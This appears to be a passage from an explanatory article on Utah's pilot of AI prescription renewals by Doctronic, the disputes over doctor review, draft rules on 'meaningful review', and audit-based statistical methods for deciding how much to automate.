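In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) explains that Surescripts shows which prescriptions a patient has filled, while a full medical record may also hold lab results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from a recent hospital stay. For example, a patient who takes an antidepressant may since have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which can make the drug risky. Her pharmacy record might not show that diagnosis, although her doctor's record would.

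The office considered three options. It could let the software renew a prescription only if Doctronic had retrieved the patient's record or the patient had agreed to a free video visit. It could require Doctronic to recommend these steps, let patients decline them, and record their reasons. Or it could change nothing. It chose the second option because the first would shut out some of the people the pilot is meant to help. The memo cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider.

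The office also argued that ordinary renewals often happen without a full record too. Doctors who cover for colleagues work through queues of refill requests with little individual review, and Utah lets pharmacists give emergency refills based on what they have on file. But the office conceded that the comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and medical history matters most in long-term illness.

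Utah could measure how much the missing information matters. For a random sample of renewals, it could obtain the full medical record with the patient's consent and give it to an independent doctor who hasn't seen the software's recommendation. It could then calculate how often the doctor's decision differs from the one made under the current review.

One of the office's reasons for the middle option is weak. The office argued that a full record adds little because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine lab tests. But in the same memo, it proposed requiring recent lab results for apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel and the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone, which are all on the list. It also proposed regular doctor's visits for patients on those drugs, limits on steroid renewals, and the removal of flecainide. According to the slides for the medical board, one unnamed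 drug has since come off the list.

### Whether a renewal needs judgement

On 20 April 2026 eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They wrote that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making" to adjust doses and check for side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Without this, patients may spend months or years on an outdated treatment. They also objected that they had heard about the pilot only after it had started. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, the board's chair, Alan Smith, recalls being told in effect that he had no say.

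The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot meets the standard of care because a licensed doctor reviews every refill, and that medical professionals vetted it before launch. These are good reasons not to suspend the first phase, but they don't support starting the second, in which prescriptions go out before a doctor looks at them.

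The two sides also seem to mean different things by "renewal". The board describes what a doctor ought to do, while the AI office's memo describes what busy doctors often do. If both descriptions are accurate, software that matches ordinary practice will fall short of the board's standard, but so does much of the care patients get now. A chatbot that asks every patient about side effects might do better than a doctor hurrying through a queue of requests.

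Doctronic argues that delay does harm. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. These national estimates don't show how many lapses a chatbot would prevent. In its proposal, the company points out that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. At three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. It could get such evidence by offering the service to a random half of the people who ask for it and comparing how many in each half run out of medicine or end up in hospital.

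In a letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, argued that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. It also warned that automation bias could affect the reviewing doctors. It wants independent studies of whether the software misses important problems, and opposes automatic renewals until those studies exist. The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, went further, telling Fortune (2026) that any clinical decision without appropriate oversight by a doctor puts patients at risk.

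Michelle Mello, a health policy and law professor at Stanford, was more open to the idea. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises her view that the pilot deserves careful analysis rather than outright dismissal. She worried that patients who skip a visit may also miss preventive care, and that nobody had planned an independent evaluation. Utah has since started one, and Mello now sits on the state's healthcare AI advisory group.

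### The pilot up to December 2026

According to the Associated Press, Doctronic expected in July 2026 to move soon to fully automated refills. Fierce Healthcare reported about seven months after the launch that the pilot was still in its first phase. It is unclear whether the pilot has moved past that phase since then. The agreement lasts 12 months from signing and can be extended once by up to a year, so under its original terms the pilot could not continue past October 2026 without that extension.

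How the second phase will work is also unclear. Fierce Healthcare describes it as a check on 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision for 1,000 patients. If each patient made one request, a 10% check would cover only 100 cases, and finding no errors would put the upper limit on the error rate at 3% instead of 0.3%.

Utah has meanwhile gone further with other companies. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three pilots that the state added in October for prescription refills, care plans for pelvic floor therapy, and first prescriptions for acne. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports that these pilots could eventually run without human review. A first prescription is a harder case than a renewal, because no doctor has already judged that the drug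 suits the patient.

On 24 November the AI office posted draft legislation for 2027 that would define when human review counts. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that "meaningful review" would mean a licensed professional evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Under that definition, checking a prescription after it has gone to the pharmacy wouldn't count, however carefully the doctor did it. Doctronic's second and third phases would therefore legally be automation. The office has invited comments on the draft and described it as "not set in stone".

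### Hospital orders that skip the pharmacist

A pharmacist normally checks a medication order before a nurse gives the drug, but many US hospitals let software approve certain orders without this check. Hospitals have used this practice, called *auto-verification*, for years. It is commonly used for simple items, such as saline to flush a drip, and for drugs that the emergency department needs quickly. The software applies fixed rules, such as those on dose and allergies.

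The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, has long expected a pharmacist to review drug orders in advance, with two main exceptions. One is for emergencies in which waiting would harm the patient. The other is for cases where a doctor controls the ordering, preparation and giving of the drug, and so can notice a problem. These exceptions depend on whether delay would cause harm and whether someone else is watching, not on how often pharmacists approved such orders in the past.

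That justification differs from the one for the New York pharmacy model, whose developers suggested that pharmacists might skip the orders the model predicted they would pass. It also differs from Utah's pilot, where the patient is at home with no doctor present. A pharmacist still sees each of Doctronic's renewals, but without the patient's full medical history.

A hospital can check its auto-verified orders by mixing a random sample of them with ordinary orders and having pharmacists review them all. To avoid automation bias, the pharmacists aren't told which orders were auto-verified. The hospital would learn very little from counting how often pharmacists change auto-verified orders in normal work, because auto-verification is meant to spare them from reviewing those orders.

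### Choosing how much to automate from random audits

An organisation can also use audits to decide which cases to automate. Suppose a payments company has software that flags possible fraud, and analysts who clear most of the flagged transactions. The company wants to clear the safest ones automatically.

Instead of relying on the analysts' old decisions, the company can pick 2,000 flagged transactions at random and have investigators examine each one fully, which includes contacting the customer. It then proceeds as follows:

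1. It sets a limit, for example that no more than 1% of the transactions it clears automatically may be fraudulent.
2. It ranks transactions by risk, using a model that it trained on other data.
3. It decides in advance which groups to test, from the safest to the largest.
4. It calculates a 95% upper limit on the fraud rate for each group in turn, stops at the first group that exceeds 1%, and automates the one before it.

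With invented results, the test might look like this:

| Group to clear automatically | Transactions audited | Frauds found | Upper limit on fraud rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest 30% | 600 | 1 | 0.8% | Pass |
| Safest 50% | 1,000 | 4 | 0.9% | Pass |
| Safest 70% | 1,400 | 12 | 1.4% | Fail |

The company would automate the safest half. In the last group, the audit found fraud in only 0.86% of transactions, which is below the 1% limit, but 12 frauds in 1,400 could easily come from a true rate above it. If the company sticks to these steps, it has at most a 5% chance of automating a group whose fraud rate is over the limit. The chance would be higher if it tried dozens of groupings afterwards and kept the largest one that passed.

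This method assumes the investigators' answers are correct, which is safer than assuming the same of the analysts' hurried ones. But if investigators recognise only 60% of frauds, the upper limit for the safest half rises to about 1.5%, and the group fails. The company could plant test cases to measure how much it should allow for frauds the investigators miss.

The guarantee also may not hold after conditions change, so the audits have to continue. The company can save effort by auditing doubtful transactions more often than safe ones, as long as its estimate accounts for the different audit rates. Suppose it clears 10,000 transactions and audits 2% of the 9,000 that look safest and 20% of the other 1,000. Each fraud found in the safest group then counts as 50, and each one found in the other group counts as 5. If the audits find one fraud in the safest group and six in the other, the estimate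 is 50 + 30 = 80 frauds, or 0.8%. This estimate is rough because a single fraud accounts for most of the total.

Small continuing audits are slow to reveal changes. If Doctronic's software renewed 2,000 prescriptions a month, a 5% sample would contain 100. Suppose an update raised the share of bad renewals to 1%. Even if the doctors caught every bad renewal they saw, there would be a 37% chance that they found none in the next month's sample. With a 10% sample, the chance would fall to 13%. It would therefore make sense to go back to full review for a while after each significant update.

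### Learning from what staff accept and override

Some organisations would rather not pay for audits, since their staff already react to the software's suggestions all day. In customer support, for example, software can draft a reply to each message, which an operator then accepts or replaces. The company could automate replies to a type of question once operators have accepted 95% of the drafts for it.

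This treats a click on "accept" as proof that the draft was right, but accepting drafts without reading them inflates the acceptance rate. If operators accept 90% of drafts unread and catch every mistake in the rest, the acceptance rate will be 95% even when half the drafts are wrong.

Replacing a draft takes effort, so an override is stronger evidence that a draft has a real problem than an acceptance is that the draft is good. But operators also override drafts because they dislike the tone, so a model trained to avoid overrides may learn the operators' preferences about greetings as well as the company's refund policy.

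The company can improve on this with little effort by hiding the drafts from operators in some randomly chosen conversations and having someone else compare them with the operators' own replies, without knowing which is which. It can also count how many customers come back with the same problem within a week. That measure doesn't depend on the operator's opinion, but it can miss customers who got a confident wrong answer and never wrote again.

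This mistake is fairly low-risk in customer support, because most bad replies do little harm and annoyed customers complain. Patients, by contrast, are less likely to notice that someone should have stopped their prescription.
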